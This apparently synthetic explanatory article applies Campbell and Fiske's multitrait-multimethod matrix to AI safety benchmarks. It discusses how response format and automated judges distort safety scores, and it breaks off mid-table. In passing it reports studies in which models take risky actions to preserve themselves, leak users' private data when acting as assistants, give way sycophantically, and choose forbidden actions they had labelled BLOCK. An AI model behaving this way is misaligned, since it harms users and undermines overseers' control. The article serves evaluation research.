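# Method variance from response format and automated judges in AI safety metrics

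## Traits, methods and the multitrait-multimethod matrix

Method variance is the variation in test scores that comes from the measuring procedure rather than the property being measured. The standard account is Campbell and Fiske's *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). One of its early examples is E. L. Thorndike's 1920 finding that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated at 0.63 with ratings of their voices. Thorndike thought this correlation was too high to reflect the teachers' real qualities. He attributed it to a "halo", in which a rater's general impression of a person influences every rating.

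People who evaluate AI systems compare language models on safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a rule for scoring the replies. Developers and auditors cite the scores when they decide whether a model is fit for release. A score depends on how the model handles the harm in question, but also on whether the model had to pick an answer from a list or write its own, and on who or what graded the answer.

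Researchers have measured social bias with both multiple-choice questions and open-ended writing tasks. In the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), a model reads a short passage about two people, such as a man and a woman who both left graduate school, and answers a question about one of them by picking the man, the woman or "unknown". "Unknown" is correct when the passage does not contain enough information to answer. Jin, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation*, turned the same templates into a writing task. They replaced the two people in the later part of the passage with "one" and "the other", told the model to continue the story, and had GPT-4 identify from the continuation which person had which role. Across ten models, the bias scores from the two versions did not correlate positively in either English or Korean.

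The two sets of scores could disagree for several reasons. BBQ includes the unbiased answer among its options, while a story prompt does not supply one. GPT-4's reading errors affect only the story scores. Bias in choosing and bias in writing may be separate properties, in which case both tests could be right. Ten models is also a small sample. Two columns of scores cannot distinguish between these explanations, but Campbell and Fiske proposed a way to collect enough columns to do so.

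### The parts of a safety test

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) divides a benchmark into two components that an evaluator can swap independently. The prompt set samples behaviour from a list of harms. The scorer-side protocol, which turns each reply into a judgement, consists of the judge model, the instructions and rubric (the written grading rule), the scale and any worked examples. A reply counts as unsafe if its score reaches a set threshold. Response format, the form in which the tested model must answer, is a further choice.

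Open-ended text and multiple choice are the dominant response formats in AI safety benchmarks. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, chose six benchmarks to cover the formats in common use. Some require open-ended text, such as HarmBench, which consists of direct harmful requests. Others are multiple choice, such as SafetyBench and the biology part of WMDP. In the latter, a correct answer counts as unsafe because it shows knowledge related to biological weapons. Tests of AI agents use a variant of the open format in which the model acts, for example by sending an email, and the evaluator scores the action.

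Scorers are more varied. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, ran eight benchmarks with the scorer that each one prescribes, and needed five kinds:

| Kind of scorer | How it works | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| String matching | Searches the reply for set phrases, such as those typical of refusals | AdvBench |
| Trained classifier | Sorts replies into categories learned from labelled examples | Do-Not-Answer |
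| Fine-tuned language model | Grades replies after extra training for that one task | SORRY-Bench |
| Language model judge | A general-purpose model grades replies by a written rubric | HarmBench |
| Text-similarity model | Compares the reply with reference answers | TruthfulQA |

A program can also check the state of an agent's environment after the test. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes such checks as reliable but hard to extend to new kinds of risk. It describes human grading by hand-written rubrics as the best in quality but too slow for large tests. Agent benchmarks most often use language model judges, despite known faults such as a tendency to give longer answers higher scores.

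Response format and scorer usually change together, because a program can read off the letter a model picked, while free text needs a judge. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) found gaps of roughly 5 to 20 percentage points between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same items on several benchmarks. It attributes these gaps to the whole protocol rather than to format alone, because the scorer changed too.

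The rubric and the threshold matter as much as the kind of scorer. Among the five benchmarks that Khan and Hadfield-Menell studied, the JailbreakBench scorer flags a reply only if it contains specific harmful details, while the ForbiddenQuestions scorer flags any reply that at least partly answers the question. A reply that explains in general terms how money laundering works, without usable steps, is therefore safe by the first rule and unsafe by the second, even when both are applied correctly. The HEx-PHI scorer grades harmfulness from 1 to 5, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell had to pick a cut-off (4 or above) to compare it with the others. HELM Safety, a suite of benchmarks, maps its judges' verdicts onto a three-level scale, as *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes.

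Most published scores don't show these choices. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or solely on the proportion of passes and failures, and that only 36 distinguished levels of severity. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 benchmarks and found that the same metric name often covers different judges, ways of averaging and ideas of success. For example, "safety score" means strict non-disclosure of forbidden information in one benchmark and a weighted measure of medical safety in another.

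Conversely, tests with different names sometimes share a method. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), a single judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored ten safety benchmarks. If that judge tends to rate long explanations as harmful, a model that writes long explanations will score poorly on all ten. A reader may then mistake the ten poor scores for ten independent pieces of evidence.

### The 1959 matrix

Campbell and Fiske treat every test as a "trait-method unit". Some of its features are meant to represent the trait, the property the test is supposed to measure. The rest belong to the method and could appear in a test of something else. Both kinds of feature produce systematic differences in scores. To separate their effects, a researcher needs to measure at least two traits with at least two methods, using every method for every trait. With only one method, a high correlation between two traits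 could mean that the traits are related or that the method affected both sets of scores.

The multitrait-multimethod matrix is the table of correlations among all the resulting scores. Campbell and Fiske computed theirs over people. In AI evaluation the test-takers are models, so a correlation of 0.8 between two safety tests means that models with high scores on one tend strongly to have high scores on the other. The matrix has four kinds of entry:

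- **Reliability** is the correlation of a test with itself or a near copy: same trait, same method.
- **The convergent correlation** links scores for the same trait from different methods. Campbell and Fiske called the line of these entries the validity diagonal.
- **The same-method correlation** links scores for different traits from the same method.
- **The control correlation** links scores that have neither trait nor method in common.

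Reliability and convergent validity are both agreement between attempts to measure the same trait, and they sit at opposite ends of a scale of how much the methods differ. The methods are as similar as possible for reliability and as different as possible for convergent validity. Running the same prompts through the same judge twice tests reliability. Replacing the judge with human graders comes closer to testing convergent validity, and changing the response format as well comes closer still.

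Four criteria follow. The convergent correlation should be significantly above zero and large enough to encourage further work, which is the evidence for convergent validity. The other three concern discriminant validity, the requirement that a test of one thing should not turn out to be a test of something else:

1. A convergent correlation should exceed the control correlations in its row and column. Campbell and Fiske remark that this seems too obvious to state, and that published tests often fail it.
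2. It should exceed the same-method correlations that involve the same measures.
3. The traits should show the same pattern of relationships whichever method, or pair of methods, supplies the scores.

In their invented example, trait A correlates at 0.57 with itself across methods 1 and 2. Traits A and B correlate at 0.51 when both are measured by method 1, and at only 0.22 when A is measured by method 1 and B by method 2. Both values are below 0.57, so A passes these comparisons. But A and B correlate at 0.68 when both are measured by method 2, which is above 0.57, so the method 2 measure of A fails the same-method comparison. The drop from 0.51 to 0.22 when the methods differ indicates method variance in method 1, provided that the tests are about equally reliable.

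Real data were mostly worse. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, while their ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The problem also appeared without human judges. In a 1937 study of rats, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when both were measured with an activity wheel, about as high as the wheel's reliability, while hunger on the wheel correlated at 0.48 with hunger in an obstruction box. The best case Campbell and Fiske found was a set of ratings of trainee clinical psychologists. For assertiveness, teammates' ratings correlated at 0.71 with staff ratings and at 0.46 with the trainees' self-ratings. Both correlations were above the comparison values in a table of five representative traits. The same ratings illustrate a check on whether traits relate to each other in the same pattern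 across methods. The 22 traits form 231 pairs, and the 231 correlations from teammates' ratings correlated at 0.84 with the 231 from self-ratings.

Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe the main weaknesses of the criteria in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*. The original procedure uses observed correlations, which don't separate measurement error from everything else, and it has no formal test of whether one correlation is really larger than another. The lack of a test is a serious problem when samples are small. Campbell and Fiske considered sampling error appreciable with 124 trainees. For an observed correlation of 0.57, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.44 to 0.68 with 124 test-takers, and from about 0.03 to 0.85 with 13, the number of models in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study. Many models are also variants of one another, so the effective sample may be smaller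 than the number of models.

Campbell and Fiske say that whether a feature counts as method or trait depends on what the test builder intends to measure. A habit of agreeing with every statement distorts the results of a questionnaire about politics, but it is the trait of interest in a study of acquiescence. Similarly, a language model's general readiness to refuse interferes with measuring how it handles fraud in particular, but it is the trait itself in a study of excessive refusal.

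### A model of one score

A simple equation shows where the four kinds of entry come from. Let x be a model's score on one test, and write

x = λT + μM + e

T is the model's level on the trait, and M is its response to the method, for instance how much a particular judge likes or dislikes its writing style. The weights λ and μ measure how strongly the trait and the method affect the score x, and e is random error. If x, T and M are standardised (mean 0, variance 1) and T, M and e are uncorrelated, then λ² is the share of the variance in scores that comes from the trait, μ² is the share from the method, and the remainder is error.

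Now suppose that the true levels of two traits correlate at r = 0.3, and that two methods are unrelated to each other and to the traits. Suppose also that every test has the same λ and μ, and that a method affects a given model in the same way whichever trait is under test. Scores for the same trait from different methods then share only T, so they correlate at λ². Scores for different traits from the same method share M, and their traits correlate at r, so the scores correlate at λ²r + μ². The table shows the resulting correlations for a method-heavy set of tests (λ = 0.6, μ = 0.7) and a trait-heavy set (λ = 0.8, μ = 0.4).

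| Entry | Formula | Method-heavy tests | Trait-heavy tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | λ² + μ² | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Convergent correlation | λ² | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Same-method correlation | λ²r + μ² | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Control correlation | λ²r | 0.11 | 0.19 |

The method-heavy tests fail because two tests of the same harm by different judges correlate at 0.36, while two tests of different harms by the same judge correlate at 0.60. The trait-heavy tests pass, with corresponding correlations of 0.64 and 0.35. The tests that fail are the more reliable ones, because a judge with a stable bias gives stable scores. An evaluator who only reruns the same benchmark will therefore not detect the bias.

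A set of tests therefore passes the same-method comparison when μ² is smaller than λ²(1 − r), which means the result depends on how closely the traits are related as well as on the method. If the traits correlate at 0.8 instead of 0.3, the same-method correlation of the trait-heavy tests rises to 0.67 and they fail, even though the method still accounts for only 16% of the variance. Traits in AI safety could be this closely related, since training a model to refuse one kind of harmful request may well make it refuse others. So failing the comparison is weak evidence of a large method effect when the harms are closely related. The gap between the same-method and control correlations is a better guide because it equals μ² for any r. It is 0.49 for the method-heavy tests and 0.16 for the trait-heavy ones. Campbell and Fiske advised researchers to include at least two traits that they expect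 to be independent, which makes the matrix easier to interpret.

The result also depends on the assumption that the methods are unrelated. If the two methods in the method-heavy tests correlated at 0.5, every correlation that crosses methods would rise by 0.245, and the convergent correlation would become 0.605, just above the same-method correlation of 0.598. The tests would then pass, although they would measure the trait no better than before. The gap between the convergent and control correlations would stay at 0.25. Campbell and Fiske made the same point about their invented matrix and concluded that researchers can usually hope only for evidence of "relative validity", meaning agreement about a trait beyond what the methods have in common. Overlap between methods is easy to find in practice. For example, three of the five scorers that Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared use the same judge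 model, GPT-4o-mini, with different rubrics.

Statisticians can also estimate the weights directly by fitting factor models to such a matrix. Applications to AI benchmarks are recent. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) used the framework on five harm benchmarks and found that agreement varied sharply by harm. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted it to 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* and found that safety benchmarks for the same concept often agreed only weakly.

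### Shifts in level and changes of order

A change of method can shift every model's score by the same amount, or it can shift some models' scores more than others. Only the uneven change affects the correlation between methods, and only the uneven change is method variance. Suppose a lenient scorer gives four models safety scores of 60, 70, 80 and 90, and a strict scorer gives the same models 45, 55, 65 and 75. Every score is 15 points lower, but the correlation between the two sets is 1, because adding a constant to every model's x in the equation does not change how the scores vary together. If the strict scorer had instead given the models 65, 75, 45 and 55, the average fall would again be 15 points, but the correlation would be −0.6, because the scorer treated some models quite differently from others.

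A uniform shift in scores can still change which models are released. If a developer releases any model that scores at least 70, three of the four pass under the lenient scorer, but only the last passes under the uniformly stricter one. A correlation matrix would not show this difference, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell note that their comparisons of model rankings discard differences in the scorers' overall severity. Someone deciding whether a model is safe enough needs the score levels, not just the order that shows which of two models is safer.

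The distinction can change the reading of a published result. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) tests whether models take risky actions to preserve themselves. The main experiment gave each model two options. In a follow-up on 50 sampled cases the researchers removed the options and had a language model judge grade the free text:

| Model | Risky rate with options | Risky rate without options |
|---|---|---|
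| GPT-5-Chat | 91.2% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 86.1% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 84.1% | 82.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 82.5% | 84.0% |

The paper concludes that the rates are close and that the options probably make little difference. This is reasonable for the average, which differs by about 7 points. But the order of the four models reverses completely, and GPT-5-Chat has the highest rate with options and the lowest without them. The reversal is weak evidence because, with 50 cases, each rate in the right-hand column has a standard error of about 6 points, and Qwen and Gemini differ there by a single case. Still, the experiment does not rule out that the format affects comparisons between models.

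Large shifts are rarely uniform, because a percentage cannot go below 0 or above 100. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer flagged 97.4% of replies to its own prompts as unsafe. At that level models can hardly differ, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell left this scorer out of the comparisons that depend on telling models apart. Campbell and Fiske had warned that a restricted range of scores lowers correlations. A scorer near its ceiling can therefore produce poor convergence even when nobody disagrees about which replies are worse.

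### Hidden relations and different definitions

A shared method can hide a real correlation between traits as well as create a spurious one. Suppose that models which refuse more harmful requests also answer fewer harmless ones, so that safety and helpfulness correlate at −0.25. One judge grades both tests and gives higher marks on both to models that write fluently. With the weights of the trait-heavy tests, the traits contribute 0.64 × (−0.25) = −0.16 to the correlation and the shared judge contributes +0.16. The observed correlation is zero, and a reader would conclude that the traits are unrelated. Campbell and Fiske describe a similar cancellation between negatively related traits and positively related methods. Using separate, unrelated methods removes the cancellation, but the observed correlation is still weaker than the true one. In the worked cases, a true correlation of 0.3 appeared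 as 0.11 or 0.19.

A low convergent correlation also has several explanations, and Campbell and Fiske tell the experimenter to consider three. Both methods may be inadequate measures of the trait. One method may measure something else, in which case an unexpectedly high correlation with another trait may hint at what. Or the trait may not be a single thing, and the behaviour may differ from one kind of situation to another. They thought this last outcome could lead to better concepts and was not in itself a reason to abandon a test.

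Desai and colleagues point out that builders of AI benchmarks often say little about the concept they mean to measure. So if two tests of "reasoning" correlate weakly, one may be bad, or the two may rest on different but equally valid ideas of reasoning. Similarly, Khan and Hadfield-Menell, who matched harm categories across benchmarks by label, caution that prompts under a shared label such as "privacy" may not be about the same thing.

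*PrivacyLens* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on 493 privacy-sensitive situations in two formats. In the question format, the model had to say whether it was acceptable for one person to share certain information with another, and the right answer was always no. In the action format, the model acted as an assistant with access to the user's calendar, messages and notes, and had to write the final email or post. GPT-4 did well on the questions, but as an assistant it leaked the sensitive information in 25.68% of cases, even when instructed to protect privacy.

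This could be a failure of the question format to measure privacy. It could equally be that knowing a norm and keeping to it under the pressure of a task are two traits, and each version measures a different one. The scoring also differs, since the questions have a fixed correct answer while a language model classifier decided whether each email leaked anything. The numbers alone are not enough to establish which reading is right. The leakage rate is more relevant to someone about to give a model access to an inbox, but that is a judgement about use and holds whichever reading is right.

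### Rank correlation, factors and item response models

**Rank correlation.** Most studies of AI benchmarks compare the order of models instead of their raw scores. The usual measure, Spearman's ρ, replaces each score with its rank and correlates the ranks. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and 0 no overall tendency either way. Without ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. For the four models in the self-preservation table, the differences are 3, 1, 1 and 3, so Σd² is 20 and ρ is −1. Ranks allow comparisons between a five-point scale and a pass rate, but a one-point lead counts as much as a thirty-point lead, so near-ties can make rankings look unstable.

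**Factors.** A factor is an unobserved dimension that a researcher infers from scores that rise and fall together. Factor analysis finds a small number of factors that reproduce the observed correlations, and gives each test a loading on each factor, which measures how closely the test follows it. It does not identify what the factors represent. The worked cases have four scores, from two traits and two methods. If a researcher extracts two factors and rotates them to match groups of tests, the scores group by trait in the trait-heavy case and by method in the method-heavy case. Labeling the method-heavy factors "fraud" and "privacy" would be a mistake, because they correspond to the two judges.

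**Item response models** use responses to single prompts ("items") instead of total scores. In the two-parameter version, which both Spagliardi and colleagues and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use, the probability that a model responds safely to an item is 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))). Here θ is the model's latent level of safety, and b is the item's difficulty, the level at which a safe response is as likely as an unsafe one. The discrimination, a, measures how sharply the item separates models above b from models below it. For a model one unit above an item's difficulty, the probability of a safe response is 0.73 if a = 1 and 0.88 if a = 2. Because the estimate takes account of which items a model passed, it can separate models whose raw scores are all close to the maximum. But the data are the scorer's verdicts, so if a judge consistently favours one model's style of refusal, that model's estimated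 θ goes up. A fit to one benchmark with one judge can't distinguish this bias from a real difference in safety.

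## Choosing a safe answer and writing one

*SafetyBench* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2023) uses only multiple-choice questions, partly to avoid the need for a judge. It has 11,435 questions, in Chinese and English, in seven categories: offensiveness, unfairness and bias, physical health, mental health, illegal activities, ethics and morality, and privacy and property. The questions came from existing datasets, exams and ChatGPT, and people checked them. GPT-4 did best of the 25 models tested, with about 89% correct, compared with about 37% for random guessing.

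### Whether choosing predicts writing

Most people use language models to write text rather than answer multiple-choice questions, so Zhang and colleagues checked whether models that chose safe answers also wrote them. They sampled ten hard Chinese questions from each of seven categories and rewrote each question in two ways. For example, one original question is which of several ways to stop food drying out in a microwave are safe. In the "constrained" version, a user lists the same methods and asks which are good ideas. In the "open-ended" version, the user just asks what to do. Zhang and colleagues gave all three versions to six models and rated the written replies by hand.

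| Model | Safe replies, no options | Safe replies, options listed | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.4% | 75.7% | 78.6% |
| Baichuan2-chat-13B | 88.6% | 64.3% | 60.0% |
| Qwen-chat-7B | 81.4% | 60.0% | 54.3% |
| internlm-chat-7B-v1.1 | 78.6% | 54.3% | 50.0% |
| Llama2-Chinese-chat-13B | 78.6% | 48.6% | 44.3% |
| Baichuan-chat-13B | 75.7% | 38.6% | 22.9% |

Across the six models, multiple-choice accuracy correlated at 0.99 with the constrained version and at 0.91 with the open-ended one. Apart from one tie, the order of the models is the same in every column. But with only six models, the 95% interval for the 0.91 correlation runs from about 0.38 to 0.99.

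The cause of the correlation is also unclear. Many SafetyBench questions test practical knowledge, such as what is safe to put in a microwave, and the six models differed a lot in general ability. A more capable model would probably do better on both versions even if it were no more careful. Campbell and Fiske's remedy would be to compare the 0.91 with correlations between different harms, but ten questions per category are too few for that.

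The middle column of the table shows how much of the difference came from writing an answer instead of picking one. On average, the models picked the right option 52% of the time. When they wrote a reply with the same options in view, it was safe 57% of the time, compared with 82% without the options. Most of the difference therefore came from removing the bad suggestions. Zhang and colleagues noticed that models given the open question tended to avoid the unsafe content that the options would have raised. The gap is probably exaggerated, though, because they only sampled questions that at least one of the six models had answered wrongly. Baichuan-chat-13B, for example, scored over 70% on the full Chinese test and 23% on the sample.

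### The gap between the formats

Wang, Teng and colleagues (2023) focused on this gap in *Fake Alignment*. They wrote open questions on five topics: fairness, individual harm, legality, privacy and civic virtue. They made the multiple-choice version by adding a safe reply from a model such as GPT-3.5-Turbo and a harmful reply from a model jailbroken with a prompt designed to defeat its safety training. The published percentages correspond to 15 questions per topic, or 75 in all. GPT-4 graded the written answers and agreed with human graders about 92% of the time on a sample.

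On average, the 14 models wrote safe answers to 95% of the questions but passed only 51% of the multiple-choice versions. Baichuan2-13B scored 100% on written answers and 45% on multiple choice. GPT-3.5-Turbo had almost no gap, at 100% and 96%. As a control, Wang and colleagues ran 100 science questions in both formats, and the averages were 82% for written answers and 76% for multiple choice. They concluded that the models could handle multiple choice in general and that the problem was specific to safety.

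The rule for passing makes the control weaker than it looks. A model passed a safety question only if it picked the safe reply in every order of the options. With two orders, a model that guessed at random would pass 25% of the time, and a model that always picked the first option would never pass. Three of the 14 models scored below 25%, which could mean that they tended to pick harmful replies or that they tended to pick the option in a particular position. Wang and colleagues describe this rule only for the safety questions, so the science questions may have been easier to pass.

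The wording may have mattered too. The standard prompt asked which answer was "better", which could mean more helpful. In a second experiment, the prompt first asked whether each option was safe and then asked for the safer one. The average rose to 58%, and Baichuan2-7B went from 20% to 47%, but a large gap remained. That prompt also made the models reason in steps, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the wording.

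Wang and colleagues proposed two measures of the disagreement. Let O be 1 if a model passes a question in the open format and 0 if it fails, and let M be the same for multiple choice. Over n questions:

- **Consistency Score** = (1/n) Σ 1[O = M], the share of questions with the same verdict in both formats.
- **Consistent Safety Score** = (1/n) Σ ½(O + M) · 1[O = M].

The term inside the second sum is 1 when the model passes both versions of a question and 0 otherwise, so the Consistent Safety Score is the share of questions that the model passes in both formats. It cannot exceed the lower of the two ordinary scores. When a model writes safe answers nearly every time, its Consistent Safety Score is almost identical to its multiple-choice score. For Baichuan2-13B, it must be exactly 45.33%. Wang and colleagues present the score as a corrected estimate of safety, but this assumes that both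 formats measure the same trait and that a failure in either one reflects the model's true safety.

They attribute the gap to mismatched generalisation, an idea from earlier research on jailbreaks. Training on huge amounts of text gives a model many abilities, including answering multiple-choice questions, but safety training covers a much narrower range of situations. A model can then learn what a safe reply usually sounds like without learning to tell safe content from harmful content. They call this "fake alignment", though the term does not imply that the model intends to deceive.

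The researchers tested the idea by training models further. After training on the safe replies as answers to the open questions, ChatGLM2 wrote safe answers 100% of the time, but its multiple-choice score rose only from 17% to 29%. Another model, MOSS, fell from 11% to 7%. Training on separate multiple-choice safety questions worked much better, raising ChatGLM2's Consistent Safety Score by 69 points. These results fit mismatched generalisation, but they fit equally well with choosing and writing being two skills that each improve with practice. A model could also learn to pick the apology as a shortcut, since the safe option begins with "I'm sorry" in all five of the paper's examples.

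*SG-Bench* (Mou, Zhang and Ye, 2024) made a larger comparison, using 1,442 harmful requests and 13 models. Each model answered the requests directly, answered them again with jailbreak prompts, chose between a refusal and a harmful reply, and labelled given replies as safe or unsafe. A trained classifier, LlamaGuard-7B, graded the written answers. Average failure rates were 0.8% for direct requests, 26.5% for multiple choice and 28.6% for labelling. Mou and colleagues concluded that most models were worse at judging safety than at answering safely.

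That conclusion depends on using plain requests. With jailbreak prompts, the average failure rate in writing was 23.5%, and seven of the 13 models failed more often in writing than in choosing.

### How a gap and a correlation can both hold

The correlation reported in SafetyBench is compatible with the gap in the other two studies, because scores can shift without changing the order of the models. In SafetyBench's own sample, every model was between 13 and 53 points safer when writing an answer than when choosing one, and the order barely changed. The same correlation can be calculated for the other two studies from their published scores.

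| Source | Models | Safe when choosing | Safe when writing | Correlation across models | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 6 | 52% | 82% | 0.91 | 0.38 to 0.99 |
| Wang and colleagues | 14 | 51% | 95% | 0.46 | −0.09 to 0.80 |
| Mou and colleagues, direct requests | 13 | 73% | 99% | 0.07 | −0.50 to 0.60 |

The intervals overlap, so the studies do not contradict each other even on the correlation. The low value for SG-Bench is also weak evidence by itself, because failure rates on direct requests ranged only from 0% to 2.7%, which left hardly any difference between models to predict.

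The jailbreak results are a better test because their failure rates ranged from 0% to 47%. These rates correlate with multiple-choice failure rates at −0.20 (interval −0.68 to 0.39). LLAMA3-8B-Instruct failed 7% of the jailbreak tests, the lowest rate of any open model, and 66% of the multiple-choice questions, the highest rate of any model. This makes it hard to argue that a multiple-choice score can stand in for a measure of how safe a model's written answers are. It doesn't prove a method effect, because resisting jailbreaks may be a different trait from recognising a harmful reply.

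The choice of judge is unlikely to explain the mismatch. Mou and colleagues had four judges grade six of the models on jailbreak prompts. The average failure rate was 29% with LlamaGuard-7B and 48% with Claude 3, but all four judges ranked the models in the same order.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the size of their gaps is not a reliable guide to current models. Gringras found smaller differences between formats in newer models.

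### What each format requires

Choosing a safe answer is a recognition task, in which the model compares answers it is given and can succeed by eliminating the bad one, even if it couldn't write the good one. When the model has to produce its own answer, it also decides what to mention, so it can stay safe by refusing or by keeping to harmless advice. For example, a multiple-choice question about a poor way to heat food tests whether the model knows that the method is dangerous, but the model might answer an open question about heating food without mentioning that method.

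SG-Bench also scores refusals differently by format, counting a refusal to answer a harmful request as a pass but a refusal to pick a multiple-choice option as a failure. LLAMA2-13B-chat failed 31.6% of the multiple-choice questions, with refusals to choose accounting for 13.9 percentage points. The same tendency to refuse makes such a model look safe in one format and less safe in the other. This is a clear case of method variance, since other models refused to choose much less often. ChatGPT did so in only 0.2% of cases.

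Multiple-choice scores also depend on details that don't arise when a model writes its own answer. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier findings that models tend to pick certain option letters and can sometimes answer correctly from the options alone. When Mou and colleagues added three worked examples to the prompt, the multiple-choice failure rate of LLAMA3-8B-Instruct fell from 66% to 23%, while that of GPT-4 rose from 6% to 25%. Changing only the prompt nearly eliminated a 60-point gap between the two models.

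Some multiple-choice tests, such as WMDP, do not measure safe choices. Epifantsev and colleagues compared the original questions with open-ended versions on two small models, and found that a correct choice did not predict whether the model would refuse the open-ended version. They conclude that the multiple-choice score measures knowledge and largely does not test the tendency to refuse. A developer could reasonably want both measurements, since one cannot replace the other.

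### Judgements, self-descriptions and behaviour

Recent studies go beyond exam questions and compare what a model selects or reports with what it does. They help answer whether the formats measure one trait imperfectly or measure two different traits, which the early comparisons left open.

In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a simulated workplace in which a rule forbids an action that the model can take. The model labels the action ALLOW or BLOCK in one version and chooses its next action from a list in the other. Three open models sometimes labelled an action BLOCK but still preferred it to the alternatives. Both versions offered fixed options, so the difference between recognition and production cannot explain this mismatch.

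Chen and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to read safety from a model's internal activations while it was judging, and applied it unchanged to the activations while it was choosing an action. At its best layer in each model, the classifier ranked a random safe case above a random unsafe one 76% to 88% of the time, so the activations still contained information about safety. But shifting the activations in the direction that makes the model answer BLOCK barely changed its preference for the forbidden action. At the standard strength, the effect was 1% to 4% as large as that of a direction derived from the action choice itself. This supports the view that judging and acting are separate properties, at least in these three models, though the experiment measured the probability of each action rather than what a deployed agent did.

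The values a model states can also differ from those its choices imply when both are measured with two-way choices. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) asked models directly which of two values they act on, then inferred their values from choices in dilemmas. The rank correlation between the two lists was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For both models, privacy ranked 14th in the stated list and first in the inferred one. A forced choice may overstate how firm such preferences are, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a version of the dilemmas that also accepts "equal" and "depends" as answers.

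Questionnaires about a model's own habits have done little better. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questions about behaviour typical of language models, such as refusing too much, and asked each of 25 models every question 30 times. The answers formed five factors. People then rated the models' replies to ordinary prompts on the same five traits. The average correlation between self-description and human rating was 0.09. For guardedness, the factor closest to caution and refusal, it was −0.14, with an interval of −0.49 to 0.16. The human ratings of guardedness correlated at 0.63 with those of language model judges, so poor human rating does not explain the weak result.

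The questionnaire was very reliable, with an internal consistency of at least 0.93 on every factor, but as in the method-heavy case worked out earlier, this did not make it valid. Direct questions and short scenarios about the same tendencies also ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. One result suggests that self-reports and language model judges share method variance. On responsiveness, a broad factor for helpful and engaged answers, self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with language model judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with human ratings. Contreras treats this as suggestive because it rests on a single test with p = 0.04 and 25 models.

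In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked whether a model can predict in which situations it will behave badly. They covered nine evaluations, including sycophancy (giving in to a user who is wrong), misuse and lying under pressure. In the sycophancy test, a model estimated how often it would abandon a correct answer in each of many school and university subjects. Across 12 model versions, predictions correlated with behaviour at 0.04. Showing the models the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but asking what "capable AI agents in general" would do gave 0.28. Self-descriptions also understated harmful behaviour by 15 percentage points compared with answers about a generic agent. So a safety questionnaire of this kind seems to measure a common idea of how AI assistants behave, plus a flattering bias.

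The exceptions depend on the trait and on the set-up. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), the relation between self-ratings and behaviour in scenarios varied by model and trait, and was negative for several traits. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, thought that earlier questionnaires were too general, and asked 11 models about the specific behaviour that they were about to test. Within each model they varied the settings and instructions, and correlated the answers with behaviour:

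| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The honesty result is the best evidence that a self-description can track a safety-relevant behaviour, although only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation across all tasks in separate conversations. The negative values for implicit bias mean that models reporting a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes gave more stereotyped answers.

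For sycophancy, the models' questionnaire answers matched their behaviour only when both tests were given in the same conversation. Their self-descriptions were fairly stable from one conversation to the next, but their sycophantic behaviour was not. Someone who gave both tests in one session would have found a correlation of 0.47 and could have taken it for evidence that the questionnaire was valid. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore recommend running the questionnaire and the behavioural test in separate sessions when the questionnaire is meant to predict behaviour after release.

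## The same safety questions with and without answer options

Gringras began *Safety Under Scaffolding* to find out whether safety scores measured on a bare language model still hold inside a scaffold, the software that surrounds the model in a product and determines what each call to it contains. The study turned to response format because one scaffold removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions. Gringras published the first version in February 2026 and a heavily revised one in October. The revised figures replace the earlier ones.

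### How a scaffold removed the answer options

The main study ran six models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2) on four benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks are multiple choice, and a program reads the chosen letter. They are BBQ, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and a sycophancy test in which a user states their views and asks for the model's opinion. The fourth combines XSTest and OR-Bench, which test whether a model refuses harmful requests but answers harmless ones that look harmful. Gemini 3 Flash judged those replies.

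Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which gave 60,112 scored answers.

| Set-up | How it works | Safe answers |
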